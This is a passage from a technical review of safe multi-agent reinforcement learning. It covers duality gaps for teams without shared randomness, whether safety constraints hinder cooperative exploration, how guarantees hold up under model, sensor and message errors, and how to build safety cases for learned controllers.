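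where $A$ is the advantage of the joint action and $A_i$ that of agent $i$'s action alone, averaged over what the others do. It is zero only if the joint value is a sum of individual values, which is the assumption that failed in the climbing game. The bounds on lost reward and on breaches each contain a term of order $\zeta/(1-\gamma)^2$ that never shrinks. At $\gamma=0.99$ this multiplies the advantage gap by 10,000, while returns cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bounds are therefore informative only when the agents' choices barely depend on each other.

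In the matching example, the leftover term is at least 2, as large as the highest possible return. Chen and colleagues nevertheless proved separately that, with small enough steps, the algorithm reaches safe policies close to the best independent ones in this example. The price-based algorithm produces an unsafe policy in every round. In their simulations, all five starting policies led to the same solution, and the policies were safe after about 2,500 rounds. The proof covers only starting policies fairly near the solution. If both agents start with the same probability of choosing 0, the proof requires that probability to be between about 0.25 and 0.37. The best value is 0.25.

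They also constructed an example in which the price-based algorithm does better. The agents earn a reward only if both choose 0, and they must match at least 90 per cent of the time. Always choosing 0 is safe and earns the most reward, and an algorithm that starts with a price of zero finds this solution in one round. The algorithm without prices can get stuck if one agent starts by choosing 0 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, because each moves towards what the other mostly does. Their probabilities of choosing 0 always add up to 1, so they never match more than half the time.

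This failure requires a perfectly balanced start. Any small imbalance grows, so in practice noise would probably push the agents towards a match, though perhaps not the one that earns the reward. The valve example is more worrying because the price-based algorithm fails there without such a coincidence.

### A theorem that says the opposite

Khan and Subramanian claim in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023), and again in their longer paper, that strong duality holds for cooperative teams. Their agents may observe only part of the system, and they may base their actions on everything they have seen so far, including shared observations. Both papers explicitly exclude shared randomness, so each agent randomises independently of the others.

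The valve example is a counterexample to this theorem. Suppose the agents choose a position only once per run, with nothing to observe beforehand, and the limits apply to the average over runs. The example then meets all the theorem's conditions, since each agent has two actions, the costs are bounded and some policies stay strictly within both limits. But the best safe reward is ½, while the best score is at least 1 whatever penalty weights are placed on the two limits.

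The proof mistakenly applies a minimax theorem to policies that each agent draws independently from its own probability distribution. The theorem requires that the average of any two permitted choices is also permitted. Averaging "both always open" and "both always closed" gives a distribution over joint policies, which independent agents cannot carry out. Averaging each agent's distribution separately gives a reward of ½, not 1, the average of the two original rewards, so the theorem does not apply in that case either.

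The argument does work if a single random draw selects the joint policy for the whole team. The results are then consistent, because strong duality holds for a team with this shared randomness, as it does for a single controller, but can fail for a team without it.

### Limits that cause no gap

The gap doesn't matter if a limit allows no harm at all, because shared randomness then adds nothing. A mixture of plans avoids all harm only if every plan in it does, so the team can follow the best of them every time. That plan needs no randomness, and separate agents can carry it out.

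The gap arises when limits force agents to divide their time between different joint actions. Suppose two roads meet at a junction, and each must receive at least 40 per cent of the entry slots. If cars on the two roads enter independently, both enter in at least 16 per cent of slots, so no independent policy can meet this requirement without collisions. A traffic light can meet it by making the roads take turns. Limits on how long equipment may run, or on how much of the work one machine may do, can have the same effect.

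### Shared signals, messages and coordinators

Agents need little shared information to close the gap. In the example with discount factor ½, a clock is enough. The first four steps have weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, so agents that both choose 0 at the fourth step and 1 at all other times meet both thresholds and earn the full 2. The valves can likewise open and close on alternate steps. Chen and colleagues find a gap because the policies they study depend only on the current state. A clock does not help when agents make only one decision per run, unless they also count the runs.

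A shared random signal works in that case too. Engineers can give all the agents the same list of random numbers beforehand, so the agents don't have to communicate during operation. The signal can be simple, because with $K$ limits a mixture of at most $K+1$ joint policies is enough. But the policies need the signal as an input during training so that the agents can learn what to do for each value.

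If the random draw happens only once per run, valve 2 never closes in half of the runs, so its limit holds only on average across runs. Drawing again at every step spreads the closures over each run.

The main drawback of both methods is that the agents must stay synchronised. If the valves alternate and one clock is a step behind, the valves never match, and the team earns 0 instead of the ½ it could earn if they acted independently. Both valves would still stay within their limits, because each limit depends on only one valve. But at a junction where two roads take turns, the same error would let cars from both roads enter at once.

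Agents that send messages don't need a common clock. Valve 1 can generate its own coin toss and send the result to valve 2 before valve 2 acts. The speed-limit signs near Nashville already send their choices down the line in a similar way. A line of 34 signs needs 33 messages. That is feasible every 30 seconds, but a similar chain would be hard to run on drones that correct their course many times per second.

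Agents can also exchange prices instead of actions. Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, give each agent its own estimate $\hat\lambda_i$ of the price on a limit $b$ for the team's average cost:

$$\hat\lambda_i\leftarrow\sum_jw_{ij}\hat\lambda_j+\alpha\,(\hat G_i-b)$$

Each agent averages its own estimate and its neighbours' with weights $w_{ij}$, then raises the result if its own average cost $\hat G_i$ is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. The algorithm keeps each estimate within a fixed range. If the limit is 1 and two agents have costs of 0.5 and 1.5, their adjustments cancel out. One agent can therefore use the part of the limit that the other leaves unused, without a central computer or fixed shares.

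Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the estimates converge to a common price. Their method requires every agent to observe the full state and all the others' actions during learning, and to exchange price estimates and critic parameters with its neighbours at each step. A common price does not let the agents randomise together, so the duality gap remains, as Kahe and Kebriaei acknowledge. Their convergence proof also assumes that the learned policy changes smoothly with the price. The valve example violates this assumption because the policy jumps from both valves open to both closed as soon as $\lambda_2$ exceeds $\lambda_1$.

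A central coordinator closes the gap completely if it chooses every joint action, but it has the usual drawbacks of central control in a large team. Factored shields reduce these drawbacks because each shield coordinates only the agents in one area. Khan and Subramanian describe a virtual coordinator that needs no separate computer. It uses only the observations that all the agents share, and it gives each agent a rule for turning its private observations into actions. Because the same shared observations always produce the same rules, every agent can work out the coordinator's decision for itself.

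Khan and Subramanian do not let this coordinator randomise between sets of rules, so that it matches a team without shared randomness. If the coordinator could randomise using a random number known to all the agents, the gap would close. The coordinator's problem is hard to compute, because there are infinitely many possible rules to choose from and the shared history they depend on grows at every step. Khan and Subramanian therefore propose learning a compressed summary of the history, which makes the solution approximate.

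A team that can share none of this has to accept a lower reward. In the valve example, changing one agent's policy at a time, as Alatur and colleagues do, leads from any safe start to ½, the highest reward that independent policies can achieve. In larger problems, this method can stop at a poor equilibrium.

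## Do safety constraints prevent agents from learning to cooperate?

Safety constraints may keep agents from discovering a good joint plan. In the climbing game, an agent that tries its part of the best plan alone can get a reward of −30. If that reward represents damage, a safety constraint discourages agents from making the trials that could help them find the plan. They may then settle for safe but useless behavior, such as standing still.

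Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* that constraints inherently limit exploration, and that this harms teams most because they have to discover joint behaviour. The opposing argument is that agents learn faster when constraints remove disastrous actions, because they have less to try. Either can be true of the same task, depending on how the constraint works.

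### Two robots and a crate

Suppose two robots have to lift a heavy crate. If both lift, they succeed, and if both wait, nothing happens. If only one lifts, the crate tips over. The safety limit allows this in at most 10 per cent of runs. If each robot independently lifts with probability $p$, the team meets the limit when

$$2p(1-p)\le 0.1$$

This holds only if $p$ is below about 5 per cent or above about 95 per cent. A team that starts by waiting and changes its policies gradually can't cross from one range to the other without breaking the limit. Giving the two robots different probabilities doesn't help, because any gradual route from "both wait" to "both lift" includes a point where the crate tips in at least half the runs. The limit therefore prevents the team from learning to lift together, even though lifting together is safe.

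A single controller could make both robots lift together in 1 per cent of runs, then 2 per cent and so on, without ever tipping the crate. Robots with a shared random signal could do the same. Results for one agent may therefore not carry over to teams. The title of *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) states the opposing view most strongly, but the result is for one agent that already has a safe baseline policy.

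A shield that checks both robots' proposed actions also helps the team learn to lift together. If it cancels every attempt to lift alone, a robot that tries to lift loses nothing if its partner waits and earns the reward if its partner lifts too, so both have a reason to try.

Agents can fail to find such plans even without a safety constraint, as in the climbing game. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) gives a physical example: two hunters may never learn to attack a dangerous animal together if the penalty for attacking alone is too large. A constrained team's failure to cooperate is therefore evidence against the constraint only if an unconstrained team succeeds on the same task.

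### When fewer actions help

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) reports that action masks usually speed up learning, because agents don't waste trials on actions that cannot be part of a good policy. In *Battlesnake Challenge* (2020), five simulated snakes learned to survive on a small grid. After 10 million training steps, games lasted a little over 250 steps without a mask and more than 350 with a mask that blocked forbidden moves, which had been the leading cause of death. But the snakes compete rather than cooperate, and a mask that prevents deaths lengthens games even if the snakes learn nothing else.

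*Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared an action mask with a safety layer that corrects actions after the agent chooses them. The controllers with the mask learned faster and earned slightly more reward, which shows that the form of a constraint matters. Because both methods enforced safety, the comparison doesn't show whether having a constraint is better than having none.

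Some shielded teams earned higher rewards on grid maps than unshielded teams, which also supports the claim that safety constraints don't prevent cooperation. However, Zhang and colleagues, who developed Def-MARL, note that shields can cause deadlocks. For example, two robots that meet in a narrow aisle may each stop safely and never get past each other.

### Rewarding new observations

Aydeniz and colleagues try to keep constrained agents exploring. Their method, E2C (entropic exploration for constrained MARL), adds a bonus for new observations to MAPPO with Lagrange multipliers. Many algorithms instead reward policy entropy, the randomness of an agent's actions, which can make a strict limit harder to meet. E2C aims to increase the entropy of what the agent observes:

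$$H(O)=-\sum_{o}p(o)\log p(o)$$

Here $p(o)$ is the share of time the agent spends observing $o$. A robot that jitters on the spot has high policy entropy but low observation entropy, and one that follows a fixed route through new places has the reverse.

The algorithm approximates this with a bonus at every step. When there are few distinct observations, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has had that observation in the current run, so it falls from 1 to ½ to ⅓. For detailed sensor readings, the bonus is $\log(1+D)$, where $D$ is the distance to the fifth or tenth most similar earlier observation. A robot that stands still soon receives almost no bonus because its observations repeat.

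In the main test, 6 to 10 simulated rovers had to visit points of interest in groups of three or four without colliding, and they received the team reward only at the end of a run. E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO with about half the unsafe behaviour, in line with the paper's claim of a reduction of up to 50 per cent. But E2C also gave its agents a novelty bonus, which the MAPPO agents lacked. The bonus may have made up for any reward lost to the safety limit, so the comparison can't show how large that loss was.

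Comparisons with constrained MAPPO without the bonus are more informative. In a test with six rovers and a strict limit, constrained MAPPO had slightly lower costs than E2C but earned much less reward. Agents with a policy-entropy bonus did worst because they failed to meet the limit and their multipliers kept growing.

Aydeniz and colleagues also tested teams of three against a learning opponent. In two of the three tasks, the constrained agents without the novelty bonus explored little at first, stood still to avoid collisions and failed. E2C agents learned both tasks with low safety costs. In the third, all methods ended with similar rewards, but E2C with a team limit reached its best level in about half as many steps. It also earned more reward with lower safety costs on two MuJoCo robots.

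Safe but useless behaviour therefore does occur, and more exploration can fix it without loosening the limit. But this only works if new observations lead towards the goal. The two robots with the crate could each make many new observations without ever lifting together. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead rewards combinations of observations that are new to the team.

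An exploration bonus can also disrupt a team that already cooperates. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) points out that one agent's search for novelty can lower the team's reward, and that its partners may respond by abandoning a good plan. The paper's algorithm therefore limits exploration so that the team's performance does not fall, but this limit protects the task reward rather than physical safety.

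### Team limits and individual limits

Aydeniz and colleagues tested E2C with individual limits and with a team limit. With individual limits, each agent has its own multiplier and estimates its own future cost from local information. With a team limit, the team has one multiplier and one cost estimate, which is based on information from all the agents. For a fair comparison, they set each individual limit to the team limit divided by the number of agents.

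Like the fixed shares for the two vehicle chargers, these individual limits prevent one agent from using what the others leave unused. In the rover tests, the team limit improved performance as the number of rovers grew. Against the learning opponent, the two kinds of limit gave similar final results. A drawback of a team limit is that the estimate of future cost has to process more information as the team grows.

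Aydeniz and colleagues also extend the cost bound of Gu and colleagues to team limits, but the extended bound can fail because it leaves out the direct effect of the other agents' new actions. Suppose a step costs 1 whenever agent 2 takes a certain action, which it does with probability 0.5. If agent 2 raises that probability to 0.51 and agent 1 changes nothing, the expected cost rises by 0.1 at $\gamma=0.9$, but the bound for agent 1 allows a rise of only 0.036. The original bound can fail for the same reason when one agent's action changes another's costs through the next state, so MACPO's safety theorem needs a larger margin than it uses.

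### Warnings only when there is danger

Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, try to make cooperation safer through communication. Their agents share a blackboard, a common memory that all of them can read. At every step:

1. Each agent estimates the probability that it will incur a cost within the next eight steps.
2. If the probability is above a threshold, the agent writes a message with a summary of its state, its intention, its willingness to give way and the estimated danger.
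3. Each agent reads up to three messages from agents in similar states and then chooses its action.

The threshold adjusts so that agents write about 5 per cent of the time. If they write 25 per cent of the time, the threshold rises by $0.05\times(0.25-0.05)=0.01$ per update. The agents train with a Lagrange multiplier. They learn to predict danger from costs they have already incurred, so the warnings are unreliable early in training.

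Patel and Truong tested Co2PO on seven simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 per run. In the four velocity tasks, several agents control the joints of one running robot. The table gives averages over these tasks. Feasible return is the best return at any checkpoint where the average cost was within the limit.

| Algorithm | Feasible return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 12.3 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 1.5 |
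| HAPPO (no limit) | 1,023 | 536.1 |
| MAPPO (no limit) | 866 | 525.3 |
| MACPO | 738 | 6.9 |

Co2PO's feasible return was 7 per cent higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Choosing the best compliant checkpoint favours algorithms whose results fluctuate, but Co2PO also led at the last checkpoint, with an average return of about 1,621 compared with 1,482.

The gain seems to come from the blackboard. Co2PO scored 2,054 and 1,468 on two velocity tasks with the blackboard, and 1,907 and 1,365 without it, almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,904 and 1,374. Agents lost this advantage when they wrote to the blackboard at every step.

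Patel and Truong measured compliance only in separate evaluation runs, in which the agents did not explore. Even there, between 29 and 45 per cent of Co2PO's runs in each velocity task exceeded the limit, while none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's did. Co2PO needed between 1.6 and 2.8 million of the 3 million training steps to become compliant, while MAPPO-Lagrangian needed 16,000. The paper gives inconsistent figures for Co2PO's peak cost, 231 in one table and 126 to 154 in another, but all are far above the limit. Patel and Truong acknowledge that this may be unacceptable in some real systems.

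Results on the other three tasks were less favourable. In one, every algorithm had zero cost, and unconstrained HAPPO scored 13 points, compared with 10 for Co2PO and 7 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Co2PO's advantage over MAPPO-Lagrangian on this task can't come from avoiding hazards, because there was no danger to warn about. No algorithm met the cost limit in the remaining two tasks.

### What E2C and Co2PO can show

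| | E2C | Co2PO |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs per method | 10 | 3 |
| Cost limits | 20 to 75 for rover teams, 5 and 20 for MuJoCo | 25 |
| Tasks | Rovers, games with an opponent, MuJoCo robots | Running robots, navigation to several goals |
| Cost measurements | Averages over the course of training | Evaluation runs only |
| Unconstrained comparison | MAPPO, in the rover tasks only | MAPPO and HAPPO, in all tasks |

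Neither set of experiments establishes that a safety limit kept agents from finding a better safe plan. In the rover tasks, E2C matched MAPPO, but MAPPO may also have missed the best plan. In the velocity tasks, unconstrained agents earned more reward than Co2PO by exceeding the speed limit. On one robot, for example, MAPPO earned a reward of 3,068 with a safety cost of 667, while Co2PO earned 2,018 with a safety cost of 15. Because the limit forbids the faster behaviour, the difference in reward is not evidence of whether the limit also hindered exploration.

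### Tasks that unconstrained agents can solve

Zheng and colleagues provide better evidence, because their unconstrained agents often completed the tasks. In the transport task, three robots push a payload past an obstacle. In the navigation task, four agents pass through two narrow openings while staying close enough to communicate. The table shows percentages of test runs with the finished policies, averaged over six training runs.

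| Algorithm | Transport: reached goal | Transport: avoided obstacle | Transport: both | Navigation: reached goal | Navigation: goal and limit met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 51.2 | 0.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 | 53.0 | 32.8 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 4.4 |
| SafeDiSTL, equal blame | 0.5 | 74.4 | 0.2 | 54.3 | 2.6 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 | 71.9 | 43.9 |

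SafeDiSTL uses a simulator to calculate how strongly each robot's actions affected the payload's distance from the obstacle, then divides the safety cost among the robots in proportion. If the three robots' influences are 6, 3 and 1, they receive 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the cost. When the cost was split equally, the robots usually avoided the obstacle but almost never delivered the payload. Splitting it by influence raised deliveries to 42 per cent of runs and made the robots slightly safer. The safety limit was the same in both cases, so much of the failure under the equal split came from not knowing which robot should change its behaviour.

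Excessive caution doesn't explain every failure. MACPO never delivered the payload, and it avoided the obstacle in only 9 per cent of runs. By contrast, in tests by Wang and colleagues on continuous-time control, MACPO prevented violations well but was overly conservative.

In the navigation task, SafeDiSTL agents reached the goal more often than unconstrained agents. Zheng and colleagues explain that staying together helped the agents pass through the openings without hitting obstacles. A constraint can therefore help a team learn if it favours behaviour that the task also requires.

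In a third task, agents controlled how much traffic entered a city centre. SafeDiSTL completed 71 per cent as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 48 per cent for MACPO and 42 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and all three almost eliminated overloading. The two older algorithms therefore completed fewer trips than the limit allowed. The equal-blame version of SafeDiSTL completed 79 per cent as many trips as MAPPO with almost as little overloading, so influence does not explain SafeDiSTL's advantage here.

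### Separating the two claims

Constraints are most likely to block cooperation when independent agents have to try unsafe joint actions before they can reach a safe plan, as with the crate. They are most likely to help when they remove only disastrous joint actions and leave a safe route to the plan. To test this, researchers could build two versions of a task with the same best safe plan, but only one with a gradual safe route to it. They would need to calculate that plan centrally and confirm that unconstrained agents can find it.

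Researchers could then train teams with and without a limit on expected cost, each with and without a novelty bonus, and another team with a shield on joint actions. If the worry is right, the limit should do much more harm in the version without a safe route. If the contrary claim is right, the shielded team should learn faster than the unconstrained one. The researchers would have to count every breach from the first exploratory step, because a team that breaks the limit to find the plan has not solved the problem on a real system.

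Another team should start with the best safe plan and continue training under the limit. If the team keeps the plan, the other constrained teams failed because they could not find it. If the team drifts back to standing still, more exploration won't help, and the researchers should look for the fault in the cost estimates or the policy updates.

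## Do the guarantees hold when models, sensors or messages are wrong?

Most of the guarantees described so far hold only if the agents have correct information. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, distinguish guarantees that hold only in theory from those that also hold in practice. They say that the guarantees of shields hold in practice too, but only if the engineer has first built a valid shield. The guarantees of constrained MARL algorithms such as MACPO hold only in theory, because real teams may not meet the theorems' conditions.

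### What the guarantees assume

Between them, the guarantees rest on five assumptions:

- The model of the system is correct, or its error stays below a known bound.
- The agents know the current state.
- Messages arrive on time.
- Neighbours follow the same safety rule.
- The costs capture the harm.

In a team, a fault in one place can endanger agents that are working correctly. Suppose a safety layer for 20 inverters uses a model that understates each inverter's effect on the voltage at a distant bus by 0.001. If all 20 raise the voltage at once, it ends up 0.02 higher than predicted, a fifth of the permitted range. Independent errors of this size would partly cancel and typically add up to less than 0.005, but errors from one faulty model can all go in the same direction.

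A faulty sensor can also corrupt the cost signal. If a voltage sensor reads 0.01 too low, a true voltage of 1.055 appears as 1.045, and the algorithm records no cost. When all agents share one Lagrange multiplier, the missed cost lowers it for the whole team, so agents with working sensors become less careful too.

Late messages have a similar effect. Suppose two robots drive towards each other at 1 metre per second each and must stay 0.5 metres apart. If they act on positions that are 0.2 seconds old, the true gap may be 0.4 metres smaller than the one they calculate. When they calculate a gap of 0.8 metres, the true gap may be 0.4 metres, but a barrier function that uses the old positions still lets them move closer. If one robot detects the danger at the last moment and swerves, it may hit a third robot.

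Proofs often omit such delays. *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies* (2026), for example, assumes that two agents can exchange information whenever they are less than a set distance apart.

The fourth assumption fails if a human driver replaces one controlled car in the line of cars that uses compositional shields. The car directly ahead of the human driver loses its guarantee that it will not be hit from behind, and every car further up the line loses its guarantee too.

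Costs can leave out harm even when every measurement is correct. Suppose robots drive in single file and the cost counts collisions but not hard braking. A robot that brakes late incurs no cost, but the one behind must brake harder, and the next one harder still, until one cannot stop in time.

### Delay in a growing swarm

*Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of delay on simulated drones. The controller uses no reinforcement learning. A route planner guides the drones to a shared goal, and a barrier function on each drone keeps it away from the others. The drones take turns on one radio channel, so at 5 milliseconds per turn, a received position can be up to 0.125 seconds old in a swarm of 25 and 0.5 seconds old in a swarm of 100.

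The barrier function aims to keep drones 0.70 metres apart, and they collide at 0.30 metres, which leaves a margin of 0.40 metres. The oldest position the drones can tolerate is then roughly

$$\text{age}=\frac{0.40}{v_{\text{rel}}}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed at which two drones approach each other. At 2 metres per second, as for the two robots above, this is 0.2 seconds. Mikołajczyk and colleagues treat the formula as a rough guide, not a guarantee, because nobody knows in advance how fast two nearby drones will be approaching each other.

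A larger swarm is also more crowded, so the researchers varied the length of a turn while keeping the number of drones fixed. Without delay, swarms of up to 100 drones had no collisions, even with noisy measurements. With delay, 25 drones did not collide if a full round of turns took no more than 175 milliseconds. For 100 drones the limit was 125 milliseconds, and it fell to between 75 and 100 milliseconds under the more realistic assumption that each measurement error lasts a whole round.

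Delay hardly affected the route planner, reducing the flow of drones by at most a tenth. The planner uses the average density of the crowd, and old positions make this average noisier but barely bias it. A barrier function depends on the exact position of each neighbour, so it tolerates old data much less well.

### Small errors in a few agents' observations

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested how MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and two newer algorithms behave when some agents receive slightly wrong observations. Of the newer two, HASAC-Lag also uses a Lagrange multiplier, and WCMASAC limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. The tests simulated a running robot, a pair of robot hands that turn objects, and a junction without traffic lights.

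The table shows the average cost per run in the six-agent robot-hand task. The errors were either random or chosen to cause harm, and both kinds had the same small maximum size.

| Algorithm | No errors | Random, 1 agent | Random, 3 agents | Harmful, 1 agent | Harmful, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 95.8 | 128.8 | 106.5 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 21.4 |
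| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 13.2 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 37.4 | 46.9 | 35.3 | 46.8 |

Harmful errors in a single agent's observations raised the team's cost by 31 per cent for HASAC-Lag, 61 per cent for MACPO and 83 per cent for WCMASAC. The average reward did not fall for any of the four algorithms, so an operator who monitored only the reward would not have noticed. The study suggests also comparing the predicted cost with the actual cost.

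Random errors in three agents' observations did as much damage to MACPO and HASAC-Lag as errors designed to do harm, although the random errors also lowered the reward by 5 to 8 per cent. Ordinary sensor noise could therefore be as serious as a deliberate attack for these two algorithms. The costs of the other two algorithms barely changed.

It is harder to tell how far the harm spread from one agent to its partners. The cost in this task records only whether one finger of one hand moves too far, so some of the increase may have come directly from the agent that controls that finger. Partners with correct observations can also compensate for another agent's mistakes. In the junction task, agents changed their actions more from one step to the next when costs were higher, which the study interprets as such compensation.

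The study also proves a bound on the increase in expected cost from one step with wrong observations:

$$\text{increase}\le 2m^2\varepsilon LB$$

Here $m$ is the number of affected agents, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error, $L$ measures how strongly a policy reacts to its observations, and $B$ is the largest change in expected cost that one agent's action can cause. Doubling $m$ quadruples the bound, and according to the study, affecting more agents may do more harm than making the errors larger.

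However, the square comes from a loose step in the proof. Replacing the agents' policies one at a time adds at most $\varepsilon LB$ per replacement, so the same assumptions give a limit of $m\varepsilon LB$, which is proportional to $m$. The measurements fit this limit better. When the number of affected agents rose from one to three, the increase in cost grew by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2, whereas the squared limit grows by a factor of 9.

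All these tests used finished policies. During learning, wrong observations would also enter the training data, and the study does not measure that effect.

### Adding a margin for error

The simplest protection is a larger safety margin. Robots that must stay 0.5 metres apart and may misjudge the gap by up to 0.4 metres can aim for 0.9 metres. The larger margin reduces performance. If the robots pass through a gate in single file at 1 metre per second, increasing the spacing from 0.5 to 0.9 metres cuts the flow from 2 robots per second to about 1.1.

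Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control*, build a margin into the controllers of automated cars. In their method, Safe-RMM, a policy trained with a version of MAPPO makes decisions such as changing lanes. A second controller then works out the steering and acceleration, subject to a barrier condition that must hold for every possible measurement error $w$ up to a size $\varepsilon$:

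$$\min_{\lVert w\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big[\dot h(\hat s-w,a)+\kappa\big(h(\hat s-w)\big)\Big]\ge0$$

The true state is $\hat s-w$, where $\hat s$ is the measured state and $w$ is the measurement error. The barrier function is $h$, its rate of change is $\dot h$, and $\kappa$ sets how fast $h$ may fall. An extra critic estimates the worst return that errors could cause, so the learned policy can train without simulated errors.

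In one simulated test, two human drivers ran a red light while two automated cars were crossing. Both automated cars avoided a collision with Safe-RMM, but one collided under a comparison controller because it had the wrong position for one of the human drivers. Across several road layouts, Safe-RMM had fewer collisions and higher returns than the comparison methods. A margin can thus improve performance when the return also accounts for collisions. But the guarantee assumes that each car has an exact measurement of its own state and that errors about the others never exceed $\varepsilon$.

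Widening a margin can also make collisions more frequent, as happened in a bottleneck when Mikołajczyk and colleagues increased the barrier distance for their drones. The crowded drones probably could not all keep the larger distance, and their filter relaxes its limits when it cannot satisfy them all.

Predicting each neighbour's current position worked better. A simple prediction that assumed constant velocity let the swarm tolerate rounds 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. But when the delay was already short enough to be safe, prediction errors caused extra collisions, so the researchers recommend using prediction only for longer delays. *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proposes that an agent send its position when it predicts that its neighbours would otherwise lack the information they need to stay safe.

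Engineers can allow for model errors in a similar way. *Fuz-RL* (2026), a method for one agent, accounts for all models within a given distance of the engineers' best one. The larger this distance, the more systems the policy has to handle safely, so there are usually fewer policies to choose from. Work that applies this to teams is newer. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) describes ROCOMA, a 2023 algorithm for redistributing electric vehicles, as the first to combine robustness and constraints in a real-world scenario.

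### From a theorem to a safety case

A theorem does not tell an engineer whether its assumptions hold for a particular machine, and a benchmark covers only the conditions that its designers chose. For a real system, engineers usually have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its purpose, with evidence for each claim. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for doing this with learned components. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, which has six stages:

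1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the system, its surroundings and the job of the learned component, and decide which safety requirements apply to that component.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into requirements that developers can implement, and note which ones conflict with the task.
3. **Data.** Since the agent generates its own data, they justify the simulator instead: whether it matches the real dynamics and covers the conditions the agent will meet. They also write a training plan and a test plan. An independent team writes a verification plan, which the developers may not see.
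4. **Learning.** The developers train the policy, record their design choices, including the reward and cost functions, and report their own test results.
5. **Verification.** The independent team tests the policy in situations likely to expose faults and, where possible, checks a simplified mathematical model of its behaviour.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the policy within the complete system and log the sequences of events that lead to errors.

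Each stage produces part of the argument for the safety case. If the evidence is too weak, the engineers return to an earlier stage.

Imrie and colleagues applied the first five stages to their simulated delivery vehicle and described how the sixth would work. The developers ran 1,000 tests. The independent team ran 500 tests from random starting positions and 250 from positions near the obstacle, and built the mathematical model from another 5,000 runs.

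| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in hazardous zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collided with the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the general tests but failed two when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend going back to stage 3. The developers' tests had not revealed the problem, which is a good reason to have an independent team run tests from a separate plan.

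The vehicle must spend no more than 20 steps in hazardous zones, but the test results give an average, which can be 15.5 even if many runs exceed 20. The success rate, measured over 500 runs, has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a result of 60.8 per cent does not establish that the true rate is at least 60 per cent.

The paper defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as reaching the goal, but the formulas for the requirements in its formal check swap them. Taken literally, they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60 per cent of runs and reach the goal in at most 10 per cent. The reported results suggest that the actual calculation used the right codes.

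AMLAS-RL does not yet cover teams. Its example has one vehicle and a simulator that Imrie and colleagues describe as a perfect match for the vehicle's dynamics. For a team, stage 1 would need requirements for the joint state, such as a minimum distance between robots. Stage 3 would need to cover late messages, faulty sensors and changes in the number of agents. Stage 5 would need to test combinations of faults, and a team of 20 has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three that could fail together. Stage 6 would need synchronised logs from all the agents, so that engineers could trace an accident to an agent that was not directly involved.

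Mathematical proofs can replace only some of these tests. Garg and colleagues reported in 2023 that methods for verifying neural networks were generally intractable beyond a few hundred neurons and that nobody had yet applied them to multi-agent systems. Engineers can verify each pair of robots separately, but this can miss conflicts among three or more and make the robots too cautious.

The process also mainly provides evidence about a finished policy, since any later update produces one that the verification team has not tested.

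### Conventional controllers have many of the same faults

Supporters of learning can reply that conventional controllers have these problems too. The drones that collided because of old position data used a conventional controller. Optimal power flow also depends on a correct model of the network, and droop control on a correct voltage reading. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) designs a conventional controller whose guaranteed probability of staying safe depends on how late its data arrives and how much is lost. The vulnerability study did not test any conventional controllers, so it does not show that learned policies are more fragile. The speed-limit signs near Nashville worked well even though their simulator differed from the road.

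The reply is convincing for simple faults in a fixed policy, but an engineer can usually predict more about how a conventional rule will respond to a fault. In droop control, a known formula gives the change in reactive power caused by a voltage reading that is 0.01 too low. For a neural network, the engineer has to test many readings, and the change may depend on all the other inputs.

A temporary fault can also change the policies of agents that are still learning. A droop controller works correctly again as soon as an engineer replaces the faulty voltage sensor, but the learning agents need further training to correct the less careful policies they learned while it was giving wrong readings.
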